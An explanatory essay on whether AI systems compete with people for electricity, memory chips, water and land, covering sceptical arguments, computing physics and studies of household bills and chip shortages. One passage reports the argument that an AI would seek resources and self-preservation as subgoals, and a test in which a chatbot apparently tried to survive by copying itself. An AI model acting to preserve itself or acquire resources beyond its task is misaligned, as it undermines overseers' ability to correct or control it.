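# Whether AI systems compete with people for physical resources

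## What does it mean to say that AI lives in the digital world and does not compete with people?

Digital confinement is the claim that what AI systems need and do stays inside computers and networks. An AI system is a trained model together with the software and hardware that run it. Most of that hardware is in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling they need. People who believe in digital confinement usually also believe that AI systems leave the physical resources needed for life to humans, because AI systems do not eat, drink or need somewhere to live. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that "AI is not competing for resources with human beings."

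The claim comes up mostly in arguments over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a global priority, and the Noema essay was one of the replies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics have made their case mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and seldom in academic work. This may be why the reasoning behind the claim is so loose. In *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving?*, Jha (2025) put "AI can't do things in the real world" first in a list of common reassurances, but other people who sound equally reassured have quite different reasons.

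### Four versions of the claim

The strongest version of this claim is that AI has no use for physical things. A blogger predicted in World of Weird Things' *when machines won’t need us anymore* (2025) that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task, would ignore humanity and withdraw into "a virtual universe of its own making". More careful writers make claims only about AI's motives. Exarchos (2025), in *Does AI Dream of Domination?*, reasoned that AI systems never had to find food or mates in a hostile environment, so their origins put no pressure on them to hoard. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had already argued from evolution in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI has no survival instinct. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, argued that AI systems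 will not develop selfish instincts unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection, and that for now their development looks more like the domestication of animals. But an AI system with no drive to acquire resources could still need them for its work, just as a road builder needs gravel without having an instinct for it.

Others hold that AI cannot reach the physical world, including Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech. By Georgia Tech's summary of his argument, an AI beyond human control would need robots or some other physical capability, plus a power source and infrastructure to maintain itself, and a data center alone could not manage that without human help. Jha rated this kind of reassurance as highly credible until 2028 and weak afterwards. 33rd Square's *Grady Booch Says We Should Not Fear Superintelligent AI* (2017) reported a talk in which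 Booch, a software engineer, gave his own version, saying that nobody is building AIs that control the weather or direct the tides, and that people can always unplug them. Booch added, however, that a superintelligence with such reach would have to "compete for resources with us", which he meant as an obstacle for the machine. This seems at odds with the Noema piece's reassurance, but both may be right, because Booch was talking about a hypothetical AI and the Noema piece about AI as it stands.

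Richards and colleagues argued that AI does not compete with people because people provide the energy, raw materials, chips and networks that AI systems need to maintain themselves. The essay infers that a superintelligence would therefore want to preserve humanity, which depends on how long AI needs people for these inputs. They were discussing how one species drives another to extinction, and found that competition for resources, one of the ways they named, does not apply to present AI. But the fact that people supply AI does not show that the two don't compete for electricity or land. When a farmer feeds grain to cattle, that grain can no longer be milled into flour for people. Richards and colleagues did not deny that AI uses a lot of energy, took worries about its carbon footprint seriously, and pointed out that people decide whether to build each new data center.

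In the remaining version of the claim, AI will use matter and energy, but the universe has enough for both AI and people. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, told a summit in 2017 that AIs will realize that most resources lie in space, outside Earth's "thin film of biosphere" (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*, 2017). Ugo Bardi also expects AIs to move into space in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he credits to himself "with Claude", an AI model. He concedes that "Humans and AIs are in competition for land", but thinks that this will pass.

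Even if an AI eventually moved away from people, it could compete with them for resources before then. In 2015 Zeljko Svedic suggested that a superintelligence would head for the Arctic and then the stars, and would take no more notice of people than a rocket builder takes of bees. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) replied that such an AI would need vast amounts of space and energy, both of which people control, so conflict was more likely than separation. Ten years later the same blog carried the prediction of a peaceful retreat into a virtual universe, but the post did not explain what that universe would run on.

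### What a program physically is

"Digital" describes how engineers represent information, not a place. *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the idea that an AI with digital goals could do without matter, because there is no digital realm apart from physical infrastructure.

A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights. While the model runs, memory chips hold the weights as patterns of electric charge. The usual kind of memory stores each bit in a microscopic capacitor, a component that holds a charge briefly. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, therefore fills 1.6 trillion capacitors. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the pattern fades if the power fails. A copy of the model normally survives on a disk or flash drive, as magnetized spots or trapped electrons. That copy is also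 physical, and it computes nothing until someone loads it onto a working processor.

To produce a word of text, processors read weights out of memory and do billions of multiplications and additions with them. Each of these operations switches transistors, the tiny electrical gates of which a chip consists, and each switch moves a little charge through material that resists it. Engineers estimate the power that switching draws with a short formula:

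P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches on each clock tick, C is the circuit's capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of ticks per second. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat in the chip, so a data center needs cooling as well as power.

Better chips lower C and V, so each operation uses less energy. That energy can't fall to zero in computers that erase information as they run, which practically all of them do. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Present chips use far more than this, so they have a lot of room to improve, but total energy use can still grow if the number of computations rises faster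 than the energy per computation falls.

Chips also wear out. Current gradually pushes metal atoms along the thinnest wires, repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints, and flash memory fails after a limited number of rewrites. Operators can move a model's file to another machine, but the model always needs a working machine somewhere. Replacement chips require mining copper, gold, tantalum, tin, gallium and germanium, which are among the minerals Bardi lists.

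The belief in a separate digital world has a reasonable source, because copying a file uses almost no resources and leaves the original in place. But running software does use physical resources, and a model that answers ten million people needs much more chip time and electricity than one that answers ten.

### Rival resources and competition

Economists call a resource rival if using it leaves less for others, as with a unit of electricity or a plot of land. The file that holds an AI model is not rival, but running the model uses electricity, which is.

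Two parties compete for a resource when one party's use leaves the other with less of it, or facing a higher price for it, than would otherwise have been the case. They can therefore draw on the same rival resource without competing, as long as neither is worse off than it would have been alone.

In a hypothetical town, households use 90 megawatts of power. Local plants can supply 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour, and an older plant can add 50 megawatts at $60. Every plant receives the price of the most expensive one that has to run, so the households pay $30. Then a data center opens and draws 40 megawatts. Demand rises to 130 megawatts, so the older plant has to run and the price rises to $60 for everybody. The households use the same amount of power as before, but their cost rises from $2,700 to $5,400 an hour. They are competing with the data center even though nobody has lost power.

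Suppose a company then builds another plant, which can supply 50 megawatts at $30. The cheap plants now cover 150 megawatts, the older plant can stand idle, and the price drops back to $30. The data center uses as much electricity as before, but it no longer competes with the households for it. In a real town, this result would depend on how soon the plant could open and who paid for it. If construction takes five years, the households pay the higher price in the meantime. If the utility recovers the cost of new power lines from all its customers, the households still pay more because of the data center, through a different charge on their bills.

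The definition of competition does not depend on what either party wants. In the Physics Forums thread *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment*, one participant insisted that AI systems "don't have needs to be fulfilled", and another correctly objected that this was irrelevant to whether competition exists. Bardi gives an example from biology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism with no brain and presumably no desires, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out.

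### Three meanings of "AI competes with people"

Someone who says that AI competes with people may mean that AI's consumption raises people's costs, as in the invented town. This can be true even if the AI system is as passive as an aluminum smelter. Boudry may well be right that AI has no selfish drives, and Mueller may well be right that a data center can do little without people, but the data center could still raise a nearby family's electricity bill.

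Testing the claim means comparing recorded prices and quantities with an estimate of what they would have been without the data centers. The estimate is the hard part, because fuel prices, storms and aging power lines also push up bills. Price does not always decide who goes without. Another contribution to *AI vs. Humans as Processors in an Environment* raised the question of whether, in a water shortage, data centers would count as just another customer or drinking water would come first. The answer depends on the water utility's rules, and price data will be of little help in finding it.

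A second speaker may mean that companies use AI to win resources that would otherwise have gone to other people. For example, an investment fund's forecasting software might let it outbid families for farmland. The software might run on a single laptop, so figures on AI's electricity use would capture none of this effect. The security researcher Bruce Schneier had this broader kind of conflict in mind when he described the public argument over AI as partly "a contest about control and power", and about how society should distribute resources (*AI Risks*, 2023). The relevant evidence is about ownership and money: who bought the land, where the income came from, and whether the fund would have won the auction without the software. Answering the last question requires comparing the fund with similar buyers who lacked the software.

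The phrase can also mean that an AI seeks resources for its own ends, which is its usual meaning in writing about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning that, whatever an AI's final goal, staying in operation and acquiring resources are likely to serve it as instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued because they help achieve a further one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize winner who left Google to warn about AI, gave the survival half of the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do what people asked of it. The other half, given in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* from If Anyone Builds It, is that matter and energy help with almost any goal. Neither half relies on instinct, so the point that AI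 never went through natural selection does not refute them.

Finding out whether AI systems themselves compete with people for resources would require testing whether AI agents acquire more than their task requires when they have the chance. AI agents are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction between them. Electricity prices cannot settle the question, because bills could stay flat for years while developers trained an AI with a strong tendency to acquire resources, or double because of AI systems with no goals at all. But tests of how AI agents behave are hard to interpret. Hinton concluded from one that AIs "want to survive like we do", but the chatbot in that test had instructions to pursue its assigned goal at all costs and information about how it might copy itself to a new server. Its apparent wish to survive may have been due in large part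 to how the test was written.

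## Does AI's demand for electricity leave people with less power or higher bills?

Electricity is a good test of whether AI's use of resources leaves people worse off, because utilities meter it and its market prices are public. So far the effect has been higher household bills, not blackouts, and it varies a lot from place to place.

### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, a figure repeated in the Grantham Research Institute's *Who pays for AI?* (2026). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household bills. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Spread over the whole year, the 2025 total is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), roughly the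 output of 55 large nuclear reactors running nonstop.

| Year | Data centers' use | Average power | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | about 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | about 1.7% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 TWh | 108 GW | about 3% |

The share for 2025 is calculated from the growth rates in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*, which were 17% for data centers' electricity use and 3% for total electricity demand.

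Data centers cluster, so their share of electricity use is much higher in some countries and regions. In the United States, they used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects that share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Individual data centers are also growing. In its slides, the IEA (2025) compared the electricity use of a large data center to that of 100,000 households, and the largest one then under construction to 2 million.

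These totals include email, video, banking and everything else that runs in data centers, and AI's share is harder to measure. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reported that consumption at AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. All data centers together added 70 TWh that year. If AI-focused sites accounted for the whole increase, they went from 140 to 210 TWh, or 43% of the 2025 total. This is a rough upper estimate, because AI's share was smaller if other data centers grew too. For the United States alone, *AI is not hiking your electricity bill*, a blog post in murmurationstwo, puts AI's share at about half, but this figure rests on the blogger's own assumptions. No exact division exists because AI-focused sites also do some other work and ordinary data centers run some AI.

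A 2023 Noema essay by Richards and colleagues, which argued that AI does not compete with people, also called AI's carbon emissions minuscule. On a world scale this was fair. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 of the largest US data centers used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, and that the power plants supplying them emitted 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (The Vanguard USA's *Study* gives the range as 21 to 31 million). If AI-focused data centers worldwide used 210 TWh in 2025 at the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, they emitted about 66 million tonnes. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes a year from energy, so AI's share would be under 0.2%, and it was presumably lower in 2023.

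The remark is quickly becoming outdated, however. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, and Gianluca Guidi, the Harvard study's lead author, described its estimate as a minimum in Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). According to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*, the data did not show how much of the electricity went to AI. Bills depend on local power costs, so a small share of world emissions is weak evidence of what a family pays in Virginia, where data centers are most concentrated.

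### How a new data center affects a household's bill

Most American households buy electricity from a utility or retailer, which in many regions buys it on a wholesale market. As in the invented town, a new data center raises the wholesale price for everyone if meeting its demand requires running a more expensive plant. In some regions, the grid operator also pays power plants a capacity price for being available when demand is highest.

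The rest of the bill pays for power lines, substations and other equipment. Regulators decide how to split these costs between groups of customers, such as households and factories, and let utilities recover them. Fortune (2026) gives an example of the usual approach: a group that uses 20% of the electricity pays 20% of the costs of delivering it. For equipment that has to be large enough for the busiest hours, regulators often split costs by "coincident peak demand", which is how much each group uses when total use is highest.

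Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced for Texas, a total of 38.9 GW by 2030. They assumed new power plants and lines would be built wherever that was cheapest, except that new gas plants had to be at existing gas sites. With 2023 weather, the bill would change as follows for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and draws twice its average power when the whole grid is at its peak.

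1. The data centers push the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. The household uses one megawatt-hour a month, so it pays $11.24 more.
2. The grid needs $32.42 billion of stronger lines and equipment, which costs $2.719 billion a year to pay off. Texas divides transmission costs by use at the summer peaks, and the household's part comes to $5.20 a month.
3. Together these add $16.44 to the monthly bill, or 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase.

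The model adds the new lines to accommodate the data centers, but the data centers pay only about $0.82 billion of the $2.719 billion cost, or 30%. Everyone else pays the rest, because the formula counts all use at the peak, regardless of which customers made the lines necessary.

Zhou and colleagues warned that these are not forecasts of actual bills. Companies will probably not build every announced project, the model covers only May to October, and the transmission costs come from an artificial network that resembles the Texas grid. With weather from other years, the total ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. With a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase fell by less than half, from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents. If gas plants could be built beside the data centers, the total fell to 0.92 cents. A household on a fixed-price contract would see no change until the contract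 ended, since the retailer would bear the cost first.

In the same model, people could run short of power if all the data centers connected and nobody built new plants or lines. Unmet demand would then equal 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity supplied. The size of the shortage depends heavily on where the data centers are. Adding 5 GW of them in Houston without new plants or lines would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the season, while adding them at Childress, a small town in the north of the state, would leave 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet. A grid operator that expected such a shortage would normally delay the data center's connection. But data centers can be built faster than power plants, and Brookings cites a projected shortfall of 49 GW in the United States through 2028, about 5% of total generation.

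### Capacity prices on the largest US grid

Unlike Texas, PJM Interconnection holds capacity auctions. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. It forecasts the highest demand for a coming year, and power plant owners bid a price per megawatt per day to be available. Because new plants take years to build, a sudden jump in the forecast raises the price sharply and brings in little extra supply. Households can therefore start paying for data centers before they open. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) blames this problem on the design of such markets.

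PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day in two years, according to *Data centres drove a tenfold spike in PJM capacity prices* (Zhang, 2026). The price reached a record $333.44 in the December 2025 auction and fell to $325 in July 2026. In PJM, the Texas household would draw about 2.7 kilowatts at the peak. Its share of the capacity cost would have been about $2.40 a month at the old price and nearly $28 at the record price.

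Data centers did not cause all of this, since old plants also closed and PJM became stricter about how much each plant counts toward the total. PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that checks whether the auctions are competitive, attributed $29.4 billion to data centers over four auctions. It has made such estimates by recalculating each auction without data centers' demand, including demand from sites not yet built, and comparing the total cost with what buyers agreed to pay. This is the right kind of comparison for deciding whether data centers compete with other customers, but it assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers. Some might have closed old plants instead, in which case prices would have risen anyway and the $29.4 billion estimate is too high.

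The $29.4 billion comes to about $110 per person per year if spread evenly over PJM's 67 million people and four years. Households do not pay all of it, because businesses, including data centers, also buy capacity. Some of the money is not yet due, since each auction covers a later year. Tom's Guide cites an estimate that Maryland households pay an extra $168 to $216 a year, mainly because of data centers. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the cost of energy itself rose by more than the cost of capacity in the region, according to figures published by Penn State. Data centers affect the cost of energy too.

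### Who pays for new grid equipment

In a November 2026 study in Nature Energy, Cornell University researchers compared the grid costs each group of customers caused with what that group paid. They examined four major US grids between 2020 and 2025 and data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. The grids serve areas including northern Virginia, Dallas–Fort Worth, the Midwest and the southern San Francisco Bay Area.

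CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that infrastructure spending across the four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Data centers caused $8.25 billion of the 2025 costs but were billed about $3 billion, while households caused just under $3.5 billion and were billed more than $16 billion. Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* reports that data centers paid 38% of the costs linked to their growth, or $3.12 billion, and left $5.13 billion to other customers.

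The two accounts are compatible, but the CBS totals are easy to misread. If all the figures refer to the same $34.2 billion, subtraction gives the remaining row of this table.

| | Costs caused in 2025 | Costs billed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $8.25 billion | $3.12 billion |
| Households | just under $3.5 billion | over $16 billion |
| Everything else | about $22.5 billion | about $15 billion |

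Households paid about $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused. Data centers left $5.13 billion of their own costs unpaid, so even if households covered all of that, it would explain about 40% of their overpayment. At least $7.4 billion must have come from other causes, perhaps the growth of other businesses or the replacement of old equipment. Data centers did shift costs onto households, but attributing the whole $12.5 billion to AI would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

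Much of the shift happens because the formulas for dividing costs rely largely on how much electricity each group used in the past, and a data center that hasn't been built yet has used none. Fengqi You, who led the study, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the grid has to expand before the data center can open. Costs also cross state lines, as when customers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania helped pay for upgrades connected with data centers in Virginia.

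The researchers also estimated that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale prices by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area, about 17% in Dallas–Fort Worth and 15% in Virginia. New York and New England, which have few data centers, saw no clear change. This contrast suggests that data centers, and not just fuel prices or inflation, were responsible. Bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because wholesale power is only part of a bill. If it makes up 40% of a bill, for example, a 15% wholesale increase raises the bill by 6%.

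Press reports disagree most about the study's findings on poorer and rural households. Infobae's *Los centros de datos de IA castigan con facturas hasta un 76%* (2026) reported in its headline that their bills were up to 76% higher. CBS News made the much weaker claim that some rural and lower-income areas faced cost increases 76% larger than those of city residents. Kantra's version is the most specific, and so probably the closest to what the researchers measured. It says the share of households that spend more than 6% of their income on energy rose 76% more in rural areas than in cities. If that share rose by one percentage point in cities, it rose by 1.76 points in rural areas, which can happen without anyone's bill being 76% higher. The result is still worrying, because these households are the most likely to cut back on heating or fall behind on payments. West Virginia and Ohio had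 the largest cost increases and were among the states with the lowest use of generative AI.

### Avoiding the peak

Large customers can cut their bills when charges depend on their use at peak times. Texas measures each customer's use during the busiest quarter-hour of each month from June to September, so a total of one hour determines a year of transmission charges. A large data center that stays off the grid for that hour can avoid $33.4 million, according to the power company NRG Energy in CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*, a Reuters report. It can slow its computers down or switch to its own generators. Grid operators don't announce the summer peaks in advance, so data centers pay forecasters to predict them. Households don't have these forecasters, and their bills usually don't depend on how much electricity they use during the peaks.

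This practice, known as peak shaving, is legal, and the rules encourage it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that it lowers costs for everyone because grid operators can plan on the reductions and build less. That is true when the busiest hour determines how much has to be built. The Cornell researchers found that data centers could reduce the need for expensive upgrades by using less electricity during 22 peak hours a year, partly by moving computing to other regions.

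But if the lines already exist, or if a data center needs them for the rest of the year, cutting its use at peak times only shifts the charge to other customers. Zhou and colleagues calculated that in Texas, leaving data centers out of the peak demand used to divide transmission costs would raise the household's increase from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kilowatt-hour, even with no additional construction or electricity use. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay another $2.30 a month. A 2025 Texas law requires a review of this way of dividing costs. Google has objected to a scenario in which it would pay about $1.4 billion in transmission charges over 20 years.

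### When a large new customer lowers bills

There is also good evidence that data centers have sometimes made electricity cheaper. A utility's lines and plants cost about the same whether or not customers use them fully. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $100 million a year that sells a billion kilowatt-hours must recover 10 cents on each. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing equipment can handle it, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour drops to 8 cents for everyone. But if the utility has to spend $40 million a year on new equipment, the fixed cost rises to 11.2 cents.

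For most of the past decade, the first outcome seems to have been more common. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Asa Watten and colleagues at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, studied prices from 2015 to 2024. They found that each doubling of data center capacity lowered average retail prices by 3.5% (Fortune, 2026). EPRI (2026) wrote in its summary that it found no evidence of costs shifting onto households.

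Other researchers have found small increases. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. They estimated that new data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or $1.70 a month for the household in the Texas example. This was about 4% of the total rise in residential prices over the period, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. For industrial customers, data centers accounted for about 15% of the rise. The researchers found no clear increase from data centers owned by the biggest technology companies, and attributed the rise to those that rent space to other firms. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared household bills near new data centers with bills elsewhere and found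 a difference of about $0.90 a month, too small to distinguish from chance. It did find some higher bills four or five years after a data center opened, but the data for those years came from fewer places.

These results conflict less with the Cornell study and the PJM figures than they seem to. EPRI's data end in 2024, before PJM's customers started paying the higher capacity prices and while many grids still had spare capacity. National averages also combine strained grids with grids that have spare capacity. With a delay of four or five years, any study of past bills would miss most of the recent construction. Data centers probably lowered bills in many places while there was spare capacity, and they probably now raise them where it has run out.

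Long Lam, Natalie Northrup and colleagues at the Brattle Group, a consultancy, came to a similar view by modeling one very large new customer under dozens of conditions. The effect on other customers' rates ranged from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 9%. The main reasons for the difference, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, included how much spare capacity the grid had, whether the new customer turned up and used as much power as it had promised, and the rules for what it had to pay.

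Some writers conclude from such differences that data centers are not the real problem. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that if demand inherently pushed up household costs, similar growth in demand would raise prices by similar amounts everywhere, which it does not. John Farrell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance blames the monopoly system, which he says rewards utilities for acting against the public's interest in cheap, clean power. In *Are Data Centers to Blame for Rising Electricity Prices?* (2026), he noted that US electricity rates had risen 30% in five years and predicted that bills would keep rising even if nobody built another giant data center.

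Farrell is probably right that most of the increase has other causes, and the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate of 4% fits this well. ITIF's argument proves less, because a rule that passes the cost of new demand on to households raises their bills only once that demand arrives. If a household in Maryland would have paid less without the data centers, the data centers are competing with it for electricity, even if a better rule would have prevented this. ITIF does show that the competition is avoidable, and regulators can change the rule sooner than anyone can build a power plant.

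### Making data centers pay

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need. On July 23 the White House widened the pledge, which remains voluntary, to include governors, utilities and developers, and said it now covered 80% of the electricity delivered to US homes and businesses, according to HEC Paris. On July 21 a House committee voted 52–0 to advance a bill that would only require state regulators to consider ways of making data centers pay their own costs. Anthropic has separately promised to cover any increase in electricity prices that its data centers cause.

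Several states have gone further. Since July 2025, Ohio has required large data centers to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. New Jersey passed a law in June 2026 that makes them pay for the infrastructure they need. In Virginia, a lawyer for the state regulator testified that households were paying 48% of the cost of a transmission project for one data center. Dominion Energy, a utility there, has created a separate class of customer, made up mostly of data centers, and new ones have to sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments.

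Such rules deal mainly with the cost of equipment. In the Texas model, paying for all the new lines would spare the household $5.20 a month, but it would still pay the $11.24 that comes from higher wholesale prices. Paying for new power plants would not necessarily prevent that increase, because wholesale prices rise in the model even with an average of 35.5 GW of new generation. Unlike the pledge, Anthropic's promise covers prices, but someone would have to calculate how much of each price increase Anthropic had caused.

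Contracts also depend on the customer staying in business. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), Dominion has told its regulator that special tariffs cannot remove the risk of a data center leaving. If one left, either the utility's shareholders or its other customers would have to finish paying for the power lines built for it.

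## Does AI compete with people for memory chips, water and land?

Data centers raise electricity bills mainly where the local grid is short of capacity. How widely AI's demand for memory chips, water and land affects people depends on how easily each can be moved. Memory chips are small and easy to ship, so a shortage affects buyers all over the world. Water is heavy and expensive to move, and land can't be moved, so a shortage of either affects the people who live nearby.

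### Why memory for AI displaces ordinary memory

Phones and computers hold the data they are working on in DRAM and store files in flash memory, also known as NAND. AI processors need a special kind of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make it by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, which lets the processor read a model's weights much faster.

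HBM and ordinary DRAM both start as wafers, thin disks of silicon that pass through the same factories. A wafer yields far fewer bits when it is made into HBM, because the vertical wires take up space on every chip and one bad chip can ruin a stack. The US manufacturer Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that a wafer yields three times as many bits when made into DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers, and that it expected this ratio to rise. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that the ratio was still rising with each generation in August 2026.

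A Samsung executive estimated in September 2026 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took about 20% of DRAM makers' wafers and would take nearly 30% in 2027, according to CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers, and each can become either three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM. Increasing the wafers used for HBM from 20 to 30 gives AI 10 more units and reduces the supply of ordinary memory from 240 units to 210, or by 12.5%. Real factories are also adding wafers and fitting more bits on each one, so the supply of ordinary memory may still grow, but by less than it otherwise would.

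AI companies also buy ordinary memory. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). This is partly because AI agents do much of their work on general-purpose servers, which use the same DDR5 memory as desktop computers.

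Estimates of AI's share of memory chip supply vary. The market research firm IDC calculated that supply agreements and AI orders had tied up about half of DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that AI data centers would use roughly 70% of the year's DRAM. The second figure leaves out flash, which may explain part of the gap.

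### Who paid more, and who went without

The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. TechRadar also reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more bits. The average bit therefore cost about 4.5 times as much. Output barely grew and AI companies took more of it, so other buyers got less, and shipments of phones and computers fell by about 20%.

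IDC's December 2026 forecast shows which buyers lost out. The table combines figures from Gangwar and from Sözcü's *Telefon fiyatlarına zam kapıda*, a Turkish report on the same forecast. The row for phones at $200 or more comes from subtraction, and the 2025 figure for computers comes from IDC's growth rate.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
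| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Phones at $200 or more | 737 million | 805 million | 773 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Computers shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The whole decline is in phones under $200. Shipments of phones at $200 or more rise in 2026, partly because some models that used to cost less now cost at least that much. The rise in the average price exaggerates how much more a given phone costs, since the average would go up even if cheap phones disappeared and the rest stayed at the same price. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10% to 30% in 2027.

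In February 2026, IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 20.6% in the Middle East and Africa and by 10.5% in China, according to Circuits Assembly's *Smartphone shipments to fall 13% in 2026 on memory shortage*. IDC also warned that phones under $100, a market of about 171 million phones a year, might never be profitable to make again. For many buyers, such a phone is their only computer and only access to a bank. Apple's customers are much better protected. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

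Not all of this is due to AI. The end of support for Windows 10 had brought forward many computer purchases, so some decline was likely in 2026 anyway. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) mentions a November 2025 forecast that computer shipments would fall by 2.4% in 2026. IDC now expects a fall of 13.9%. The difference, about 34 million computers, is a reasonable first estimate of how much the worsening shortage reduces shipments in one year. It may be too low because the November forecast already allowed for some shortage.

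Businesses have also gone without memory chips. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that W5 Technologies, a defense equipment maker in Arizona, lost a shipment of servers when its supplier diverted them to a "more important order". Framework, a small computer company, had to cut the memory in machines that customers had already ordered. Memory makers now want contracts of up to five years, with 25% to 30% of the price paid in advance, which small buyers can rarely afford.

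AI companies also pay the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These companies keep buying because they expect to earn more from each chip than a family gains from a cheap laptop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" for so much scarce DRAM to sit in personal computers, though he later complained that people had taken this out of context.

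### When the memory shortage might end

Memory makers can expand only slowly. They need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where wafers are processed, and Micron reported that these were taking longer to build. It planned to open one factory in Idaho in mid-2027 and a second by the end of 2028, but its first New York factory would not supply chips until 2030. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year.

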